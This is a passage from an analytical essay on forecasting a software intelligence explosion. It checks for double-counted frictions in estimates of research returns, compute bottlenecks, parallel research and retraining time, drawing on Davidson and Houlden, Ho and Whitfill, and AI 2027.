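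The fourth row, by contrast, may cut r too little. In the paper's equations, labour and experiment compute each account for half of research input. If both grew equally fast in the past and only labour grows in the future, r should fall by half, not by a quarter. A cut of a quarter fits the equations only if the compute that mattered for experiments grew about a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is possible, since the number of large experiments arguably did not grow much, but Davidson and Houlden don't measure it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the labour share at only about a third, which would bring the final r down to about 0.5. All of this assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. If it can't, as Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), software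 alone could explode only under conditions in which a constant human workforce could already have caused an explosion.

When r drops below 1, progress slows gradually. At an r of 0.8, each doubling takes only about 5 per cent longer than the one before, and after an eightfold speed-up, the first ten doublings still take less than five months. The difference builds up over time, so three years of AI progress take about six months with an r of 1.2 but almost a year and a half with an r of 0.8.

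Davidson and Houlden's second estimate of r counts only improvements in the cost of running AI systems, not gains in capability. It also starts from 1.4. They lower it to about 1 because training efficiency can improve up to twice as fast as running efficiency, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for post-training techniques such as shrinking a finished model. They call this broadly consistent with the first estimate of 1.2, but the second estimate leaves out the two hardware cuts and the one for 2030. With all three cuts it would be about 0.3 to 0.6, so the two estimates agree only because the second omits them.

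### The initial speed-up

The other parameter with a possible double discount is the initial speed-up at full automation. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. Several methods put the speed-up far below 900:

- The survey of five researchers gives 10 or 28, after Davidson and Houlden double its two averages to convert them from AI progress as a whole to software progress.
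- The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, asked researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The answer was 40 per cent slower, from which they calculated a speed-up of 21.
- The same forecasters added up particular savings, such as smaller experiments and better priorities. They got 5 for a system that codes as well as the best humans, which is roughly comparable to the definition above. Their 417 is for a much more capable AI researcher.
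- The paper's own equations give 15. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times.

The geometric mean of the five comparable figures is about 13, so the median of 8 is a discount of about 40 per cent. The estimates of 21, 5 and 15 already allow for limited computing power. Cutting further because AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips would therefore largely count the same limit twice.

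In the model, progress before full automation can lower the pace by making further improvements harder to find, and it can also lower r by bringing software closer to its limits. A forecast can therefore include both reductions for the same progress. Here, part of the discount from 13 to 8 is for easy gains that weaker AI systems may already have made, and the cut in r for 2030 seems to account for those gains too.

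The size of the first effect depends on how much earlier AI systems add to the normal trend in software progress. At the paper's median values, a tenfold improvement in software reduces the pace of further improvement by 44 per cent if research labour and hardware stay the same. If the whole discount from 13 to 8 were for easy gains, earlier AI systems would have to improve software about eightfold beyond what human researchers would have achieved by then. That is conceivable, but the paper doesn't estimate it.

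A variant of the model simulates the transition to full automation directly. AI systems at first speed up software progress by 10 per cent, and their contribution grows over five years to the full speed-up. Since this version includes the progress before full automation, Davidson and Houlden remove the 2030 cut, which returns r to 1.7, and put the limits of software three orders of magnitude further away.

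| Outcome | Main model | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 years of AI progress within one year | 56% | 59% |
| Over 10 years within one year | 17% | 32% |
| Over 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| Over 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

A reader of *How quick and big* asked how earlier AI could weaken the effect of full automation and yet make the explosion larger. Davidson replied that he had already adjusted r and the distance to the limits for earlier progress in the main model, and that removing those adjustments mattered more than simulating the transition. With the parameters unchanged, the gradual version is slower. So the main model's adjustments reduce the effect of full automation more than simulating the earlier progress does, at least for the most extreme outcomes.

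The gradual version keeps one discount. It still uses a speed-up of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, and Davidson and Houlden chose 8 partly because earlier AI would have made the easy gains. The simulation now accounts for those gains itself, so they are probably counted twice. Correcting this would make the forecast faster, but only the part of the 40 per cent meant for easy gains should be removed. The rest was for general caution, and Davidson and Houlden don't say how they divided it.

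### Results and later revisions

Davidson and Houlden ran the main model many times, drawing each parameter's value from its range. They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress in under four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. They think a year of progress 30 times faster than today would require a major change in how AI works.

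They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. It assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out both a sudden breakthrough and a sudden end to progress. The results hardly change if companies must also shorten their training runs as progress accelerates. The model holds hardware constant after full automation, which makes the forecast slower than if companies keep buying chips. By the test used here, the reductions to r for hardware are correct only under that assumption, so anyone who adds hardware growth must also remove them.

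The most uncertain parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden listed the ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain and added up the possible gains. They then lowered the top of the range to ten orders of magnitude, partly because they saw "some risk of double counting" between items on the list. They had originally calculated the upper total as 12, but a reader of *How quick and big* found that it should be 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final figure at ten, so the discount doubled from two orders of magnitude to four without any new evidence of overlap. When he tried 16 instead of ten, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15 per cent, while the chance of more than three years barely changed.

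Another reader suspected that the parameter estimates counted some factors twice, but didn't say which ones and thought a closer look might change their mind.

The historical estimate that the calculation starts from has since changed, and Ho and Whitfill's newer value for language models is higher than the one for vision. Chan and colleagues cite a range of 1.2 to 1.9. Applying the same five adjustments to that range would give a final r of about 1.0 to 1.6.

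In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used the average of these estimates, an r of 1.39, without any of the adjustments. They list most of the same problems, including the upward bias from growing hardware and the missing post-training gains, but don't calculate a net effect. In their illustration, progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, far sooner than one would expect from an r of 1.39 alone. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, it would take about 66 doublings, even if r never fell. Most of the difference comes from how much each paper assumes extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment.

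Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, modelers could tell whether to cut r by a quarter, a half or two thirds when experiment compute stops growing.

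## Experiment compute that grew in the past and is held fixed in the forecast

AI researchers have always wanted more computing power for experiments than they could get, and the historical data already reflect that shortage. But the shortage kept easing because companies bought more chips every year. If a forecast holds compute fixed, a discount for the end of that growth is therefore usually justified, and the more common error is to make the discount too small.

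### An estimate from inside the laboratories

Ho and Whitfill estimated r mainly from growth at OpenAI since late 2022. They use continuous annual growth rates, on which a rate of 1.1 means tripling each year:

- Spending on compute grew at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- The training efficiency of language models grew at 1.1, or threefold a year.

To combine staff and compute into one research input, they use a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use for production with two inputs:

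R = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

K is experiment compute and L is labour. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research input R rises when compute rises by one per cent. Doubling both inputs doubles R. Labour can partly make up for missing compute, and R can keep rising without limit as labour grows, but each doubling of labour alone multiplies R by only 2^(1−ε).

If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on chips yields as much as the last dollar spent on people, and ε equals compute's share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, a compute share of 59 per cent. Ho and Whitfill get about 75 per cent when they count only research staff, add stock-based pay and include a broader set of research costs. They set ε to the average, 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate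 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is consistent with this value.

Research input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by the same method because they assume that staff, experiment compute and efficiency all triple each year.

That value of r applies only while compute and labour both grow. On fixed hardware, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not K, so r falls by two-thirds, from 0.96 to 0.32. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 64 per cent longer than the last.

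The right cut to a labour-only estimate is the share of past growth in research input that came from compute. This equals compute's share of spending only if compute and staff grew at the same rate. A modeller who credits all the progress to staff gets 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.29. If she cuts that by two thirds because compute accounts for two thirds of research input, she gets 0.43, which is about a third too high. Compute grew faster than staff and contributed 75 per cent of the growth in research input, so the right cut is 75 per cent, which gives 0.32.

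The table below keeps Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and changes only the compute elasticity.

| Compute elasticity | Basis | r while both inputs grow | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All progress credited to labour | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.29 | A reader's guess about Anthropic | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | Davidson and Houlden's equations | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.59 | OpenAI's salaries and research compute | 0.99 | 0.40 |
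| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | Their more detailed accounting | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 1 | Compute as the only research input | 0.85 | 0 |

With compute fixed, r exceeds 1 only if the elasticity is below about 0.16, but spending shares may overstate the elasticity. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's study of compute bottlenecks guessed that Anthropic would work 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips, even though it spends more on chips. Companies also buy chips to earn revenue or to prepare for automated research, and some get them through partnerships at what may not be market prices.

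Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take the opposite extreme in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion.

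The growth rates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's total spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Assuming threefold growth for experiment compute would raise the fixed-compute r from 0.32 to 0.36. Ho and Whitfill also warn that their input leaves out academic research, which the companies draw on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

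The 0.32 figure counts only training efficiency, so it is not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Multiplying it by their factors of 2 for greater capability and 1.45 for post-training would raise it to 0.93, before any reduction for hardware scale or worsening returns.

### What a count of papers or authors measures

Ho and Whitfill apply the same two-thirds cut to estimates of r from paper counts. This is correct if paper counts track the whole research input, both labour and compute. If they track only labour, the cut has to account for how fast compute grew.

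Paper counts probably miss most of the growth in compute but may capture some of it, since researchers who can't run their experiments publish less. The vision estimate of 1.4 comes from a count of authors, which measures labour.

At OpenAI's growth rates, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.47 with compute fixed if the author count tracks both labour and compute, and to 0.34 if it tracks labour alone. But many of the authors worked in universities, where compute probably grew more slowly. If compute grew half as fast as the number of authors, it contributed half the growth in research input, and r falls to 0.7. Choosing between these values requires knowing how fast experiment compute per author grew during the period, and nobody has published that figure.

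The chess data have the opposite problem, because the research input is the number of tests that developers ran, and every test takes computing time. On fixed hardware, a larger team of AI developers could not run proportionally more tests, so an r of 0.83 is also too high for that case.

### If only large experiments matter

The discount would be a double count in one situation, where researchers learn what they need only from near-frontier experiments (those that use, say, 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run). Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He is less sure that the number has fallen for individual companies.

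If he is right about the numbers and only these experiments matter, the number of useful experiments did not grow in the past, so holding it fixed in the forecast changes nothing. The estimate of 1.29 from staff alone would then already fully reflect the scarcity of experiment compute, and cutting it by 75 per cent would count that scarcity twice, even if compute were a severe bottleneck.

However, a forecast can't simply use 1.29, because automated research would increase labour far more than hiring ever did. At some point there may be more labour than a fixed number of experiments can use, depending on how well labour can replace compute.

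### Whether labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, with Cobb-Douglas as the borderline case of exactly 1. If labour and compute are complements and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace of research above a certain ceiling.

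Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They collected headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and training compute, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In the first version of their study, the estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

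They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. These experiments became more expensive as frontier models grew, and the laboratories kept paying for them. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

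We can't tell from the data which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they estimated it by multiplying training compute by a single ratio taken from OpenAI's 2024 spending. The number of near-frontier experiments, an input in the second specification, is therefore constant by construction. They favoured the second specification but changed their views only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

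Before this study, sceptics of an explosion had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. In Davidson's version of the model, where labour and compute start out equally important, a value of 0.7 would cap software progress at about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates put the cap anywhere from 2 to 100 times. Davidson rejects the low figures for several reasons:

- The economic studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several factors of ten.
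- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- Given time, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might do this in days.
- Some routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a finished model, need little experiment compute.

He also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. He bases this on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, of how much could be gained from better ideas, smaller experiments and stopping failed runs early, and a sceptic could disagree with that judgement.

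Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He says the difference hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but by his formula it matters sooner. With ten times the labour, progress is 2.8 times as fast at 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. With a thousand times the labour, it is 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. He put the chance of a large explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, defining "large" as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

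Ryan Greenblatt replied to Davidson that the historical record is evidence against compute and labour being strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labour by three or four. If neither could replace the other, the extra compute should have become nearly worthless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Whitfill objected that compute also became enormously cheaper, so the change in quantities means little unless compared with the change in prices. Davidson accepted Greenblatt's point for raw compute, but noted that it applies less strongly to near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less.

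Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose researchers think a tenth as fast and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped speeding up progress at exactly today's human level. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against a hard limit set by near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

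A modeller who adopts a ceiling should not also apply the Cobb-Douglas cut, because both account for the same fixed hardware. If labour and compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, the ceiling model cuts r by half at the start, by two thirds once labour has grown 30-fold, and by 80 per cent once labour has grown a thousandfold.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson uses this as another argument against the bottleneck, since neither experiments nor AI labour is then fixed. When readers raised the same point about their study, Whitfill and Wu accepted that an explosion could happen even if the two inputs are complements, provided the returns to research were high enough for both.

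But past researchers also benefited from cheaper experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas, Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 already includes that benefit, so raising 0.32 because experiments get cheaper would count it twice. We can check this by treating experiments, rather than compute, as the input. If experiments became cheaper as fast as software improved, their number grew at 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 a year, and r is 0.58. This r needs no cut for fixed hardware, because experiments and AI labour both grow with software. The forecast is the same as with 0.32, and each doubling takes 64 per cent longer than the last if λ is 1.

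### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Davidson and Houlden base their separate cut for hardware scale, from 3 to 1.7, on a comparison of two image recognition studies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from language models.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the actual improvement from all the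 changes together was 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped. Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they reversed several later refinements to the transformer, the gap stayed about the same at every size, so the benefit of those refinements doesn't seem to depend on scale.

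Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 budgets and account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together these two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Rising compute can look like software progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and at least 352-fold at 2023 budgets. That growth came from larger budgets and required no new invention. On fixed hardware, a company would keep the gains it had already made, but old ideas would stop becoming more valuable each year.

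The fitted curves start at 10^16 computing operations and are extrapolated to a 2023 budget about a million times larger. The two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the curves' slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But few researchers have studied how LSTMs behave at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't experiment with training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference from the original estimate.

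Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for efficiency growth of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. In logarithmic terms, the small-scale rate is 44 per cent of the frontier rate, which would justify a slightly larger cut than Davidson and Houlden's 9/16. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found growth of about 1.6 times a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed.

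These small-scale rates may still be too pessimistic for a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit it, so capability stops improving once hardware is fixed. They also offer a rival explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results, which is that researchers developed algorithms for large scale because companies kept scaling up. If hardware had stopped growing, researchers would have had reason to look for algorithms that made better use of existing hardware. If so, those algorithms would replace part of the lost advantage, and the full cut would be too large.

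### The newest estimates of the pace

The size of the scale effect depends on how fast software efficiency is improving, and recent estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that all imply gains of about three- or fourfold a year. Studies of newer models give higher figures. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models with similar capability and found that the compute required fell by a median of about tenfold a year. Individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and Ho, Denain and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable". Cunningham and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for an estimate of tenfold a year across all stages of development. The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might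 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability using the least compute between 2023 and 2025.

The next table puts these rates into Ho and Whitfill's calculation, with research input growing at 1.15 throughout.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | r while both inputs grow | r with compute fixed |
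|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to the frontier | 2.1 times | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill's figure | 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, and Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Only the highest estimate gives an r above 1 on fixed hardware. Adding Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2 for capability would also raise r for the tenfold estimate above 1, to about 1.3. But a modeller who starts from the tenfold estimate should leave out their factor of 1.45 for post-training, because that estimate already covers all stages of development.

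A high rate of catch-up also needs careful interpretation, because it measures progress at a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured progress the same way in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and Davidson and Houlden use the resulting 16-month doubling time as their fixed-scale rate. The same type of measurement therefore supports a large discount when taken from older vision data and a much faster forecast when taken from recent language data.

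### Separating scale from scarcity

A modeller who cuts r both for scarce experiments and for fixed scale assumes that these are separate frictions. Holding compute fixed lowers r from 0.96 to 0.32, and then replacing threefold progress with Gundlach's 1.6-fold lowers it to 0.14. If the two cuts partly cover the same loss, 0.14 is too low.

They can even work against each other. As the largest training runs grow, each near-frontier experiment takes more compute, so a company needs more just to run the same number. If the largest runs stop growing, the compute needed per experiment stops rising too. If only near-frontier experiments matter, the modeller should start from 1.29 and cut only for scale, not for scarcity, which gives 0.55.

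An experiment could measure the two effects by giving comparable research teams different amounts of total compute and different limits on the size of a single run. Suppose doubling the number of runs alone makes progress 20 per cent faster, and raising the size limit alone makes it 15 per cent faster. If doing both makes progress about 38 per cent faster, the effects multiply and both cuts are justified. If doing both makes it only 25 per cent faster, the effects overlap, much like the component gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were smaller together than apart. If extra small runs help only when researchers can also test the results at large scale, the frictions are linked and a single correction should cover both.

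The teams' discoveries would also matter. If teams limited to small runs never find algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, however many runs they get, then the limit on run size is a separate friction. Gundlach and colleagues suspect something like this, because such an algorithm can look unremarkable in a small test.

No published experiment separates the effects this way. A 2026 study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, comes closest to testing what AI labour can do with small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found the first improvements cheaply. The agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The spending covered both running the agents and the chips for experiments, so the result doesn't show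 which of the two limited their progress. The curve also comes from a single run.

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to receive randomly assigned compute budgets, though they note that testing ideas at frontier scale takes enough hardware for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such trials cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. It would cost even less for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. To separate the benefit of running larger experiments from the benefit of running more of them, the survey would also need to ask how much managers would gain from twice the compute if no single experiment could be larger than today's.

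## Parallel researchers and training runs when research speeds up

Human researchers have always duplicated some of each other's work and waited for training runs to finish, so the historical data already reflect both frictions. But either friction could have a larger effect once research speeds up. A workforce that grows very quickly may struggle to divide up the work, and training runs may go from taking up a small part of each development cycle to taking up most of it.

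### Why r already includes duplication

Duplication among parallel researchers lowers λ, and r is λ/β, so an estimate of r from historical data already reflects any duplication in that data. A modeller who then reduces r to account for the same duplication counts it twice.

The computer vision data, for example, imply an r of about 1.4 but don't determine λ. A modeller who assumes no duplication sets λ to 1 and needs a β of 0.71 to match the data. If she sets λ to 0.5 instead, she needs a β of 0.36. With a lower λ, the growing number of authors contributed less than their headcount suggests, so the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly to explain the same efficiency gains. If she lowers λ to 0.5 but leaves β at 0.71, r drops to 0.7 and her model no longer fits the data.

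A forecast still needs λ itself, because λ determines the size of the first jump at full automation. The table below keeps r at 1.4 and applies Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold rise in research labour. For simplicity, it assumes that labour is the only research input and that the whole rise comes from extra researchers working in parallel.

| λ | β | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Software doublings before the pace doubles again |
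|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 900 times | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 117 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 30 times | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 8 times | 12 |

All four rows fit the vision data equally well and predict an explosion, but the first starts more than a hundred times faster than the last. A modeller can therefore use a low λ for the first jump without counting duplication twice, as long as she doesn't change r.

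### A jump far faster than any in the data

A 900-fold rise in labour is unprecedented in speed but not in size, since the number of computer vision authors grew several hundredfold between 2012 and 2022. That number would have taken more than ten years to grow 900-fold, and OpenAI's staff would take eight years at their recent growth rate. In that time a field can split into specialities, build shared tools and train its newcomers.

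The only direct estimate of λ, the 0.39 for chess engines, comes from 11 years in which testing grew roughly tenfold. Extending it to a 900-fold rise gives a speed-up of about 14, but the chess data don't show whether the relation would hold for a jump that large and sudden.

Ho and Whitfill point out a flaw in the law of motion itself. It has no upper limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers, software would improve without limit almost at once. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They report an alternative by Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can achieve. It combines software efficiency S and research input R in a function that, without its weights and other constants, has the form:

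(S^ρ + R^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ (rho) below zero

Because ρ is negative, the smaller of the two quantities mostly determines the result, which never exceeds S, however large R becomes. If ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to S × R / (S + R). If S and R both start at 1, multiplying R by 900 raises the result only from 0.5 to just under 1, so the pace of research at most doubles. If R instead starts at 0.01, far below S, the same 900-fold increase raises the result about 91 times.

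Whether adding the ceiling counts a friction twice therefore depends on how close past research came to it. Nobody has measured this, and Ho and Whitfill admit that Trammell's equation is harder to estimate than the original. If researchers were far below the ceiling, it barely affected the historical data, and including it in a model adds a new friction. If they were close to it, extra researchers were already achieving little, which would lower an estimate of λ from those years. Adding the ceiling to a model that uses such a λ would count the same crowding twice.

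In this form, the ceiling shrinks the first jump without preventing an explosion. The ceiling and the AI workforce on fixed hardware both double whenever software doubles, so acceleration still requires only an r above 1. But the ceiling might rise more slowly than software improves. If r is 1.4, an explosion limited by the ceiling would keep accelerating only if each doubling of software raised the ceiling by at least 0.71 doublings.

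Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes three possible outcomes after automation, in which the limit on parallel research has no effect, slows the explosion, or prevents it. The outcome can depend on how much developers gain from investing in technology that makes AI research easier to divide up. Epoch AI also notes that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, since each AI system can become more intelligent and better at judging what to try.

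### A 100-day development cycle

Training time needs a different adjustment, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. Suppose a developer's researchers spend 60 days finding improvements, and a training run then takes 40 days to build them into a new model. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, finding the same improvements takes 6 days but training still takes 40, so the full cycle falls from 100 days to 46.

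Dividing the whole 100-day cycle by ten gives 10 days, which wrongly speeds up the training run as well. A modeller who correctly gets 46 days, but then adds 40 because training is slow, counts the training run twice and ends up with 86. The run still takes 40 days, but its share of the cycle rises from 40 per cent to 87 per cent when the cycle shortens to 46 days.

The developer could also keep the 100-day cycle and put ten times as much research into each new model. Research would then be ten times as fast on average. But the AI researchers themselves would improve only every 100 days, which would weaken the feedback loop. Training delays therefore hinder acceleration more than they hinder progress at a constant speed.

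Researchers keep working while the latest model trains. If research and training had always overlapped completely, the old cycle would have lasted 60 days, the time research took, and training would not have slowed it. Once research took only 6 days, each cycle would last 40 days because of the training run. The historical data would therefore not include the training delay, which would appear only after research accelerated.

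### Davidson's analysis of retraining

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson studied how much training time would slow such an explosion. He first asks how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His median estimate without retraining is about 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

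With retraining, the developer must halve both the research time and the training time to double the overall pace. It can halve the training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model in the same time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. The pace therefore doubles after 6 software doublings instead of 5, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double after every software doubling, retraining raises the number needed from 1 to 2, so acceleration takes twice as long.

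To reach 10 days in the example above, the 40-day training run has to shrink to 4 days, which uses up about 3.3 doublings of training efficiency. The modeller can then correctly divide the whole cycle by ten, but must subtract those doublings from the gains in capability.

Davidson then simulated an explosion that starts from an AI system trained for 100 days, with software improving ten times faster than today and doubling in effectiveness about once a month. In one version, every new algorithm immediately improves the AI researchers, which fits advances such as better prompting or tool use. In the other, half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training of the AI. After 60 days, each unit of training is four times as effective as at the start, but the AI's total effective training has grown by only 60 per cent, because the original 100-day run still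 accounts for most of it.

The table shows how many months each simulation takes to reach infinite capability. Davidson uses this as a convenient endpoint, but real systems would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day initial run | Months with a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
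| 2 | 3 | 10 | not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the initial run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Both increases are far larger than the 20 per cent in the theoretical analysis. They differ because in the theory developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when research is fully automated. The simulation starts at full automation with runs as long as today's. It therefore fits a sudden jump in AI capability better, while the theory better fits a gradual rise.

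A modeller who thinks companies will shorten their training runs before research speeds up should not triple the length of her forecast. Her model should still include the efficiency gains that companies use to shorten the runs, but adding a threefold delay would count long runs that no longer exist.

### Whether Davidson's starting pace includes training delays

Davidson's simulation might count some training time twice, because its starting pace is ten times the current one, and today's developers already wait for training runs. Whether it does depends on how waiting affected past progress. If training only delayed each improvement by three months, improvements appeared later but at the same rate, so the measured doubling time is the same as it would have been without the delay. In that case, adding retraining to the feedback loop does not count any training time twice.

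If researchers had to stop work during training, the measured pace would already include the delay, and the simulation would count it twice. Davidson puts training runs at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years, so training would account for 12 to 25 per cent of the cycle, and his research phase would be up to a third too long. That error is small compared with a threefold slowdown, and it is probably smaller still because researchers mostly keep working during training.

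### AI 2027 and human-only research time

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that supports the takeoff in the *AI 2027* scenario, starts from research time instead of r. It estimates how long human researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would need to get from one AI milestone to the next. It then divides that time by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up software research, and lets the multiplier grow exponentially between milestones.

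The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do all the coding that the best human engineers do. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The last two are an AI that is far better than any human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence, which is far better than any human at every cognitive task.

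| From | To | Human-only research time | Multiplier at start and end | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 and 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 and 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years |

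These are medians of wide distributions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. In the second row, the multiplier averages about 64, which shortens 19 years to less than four months.

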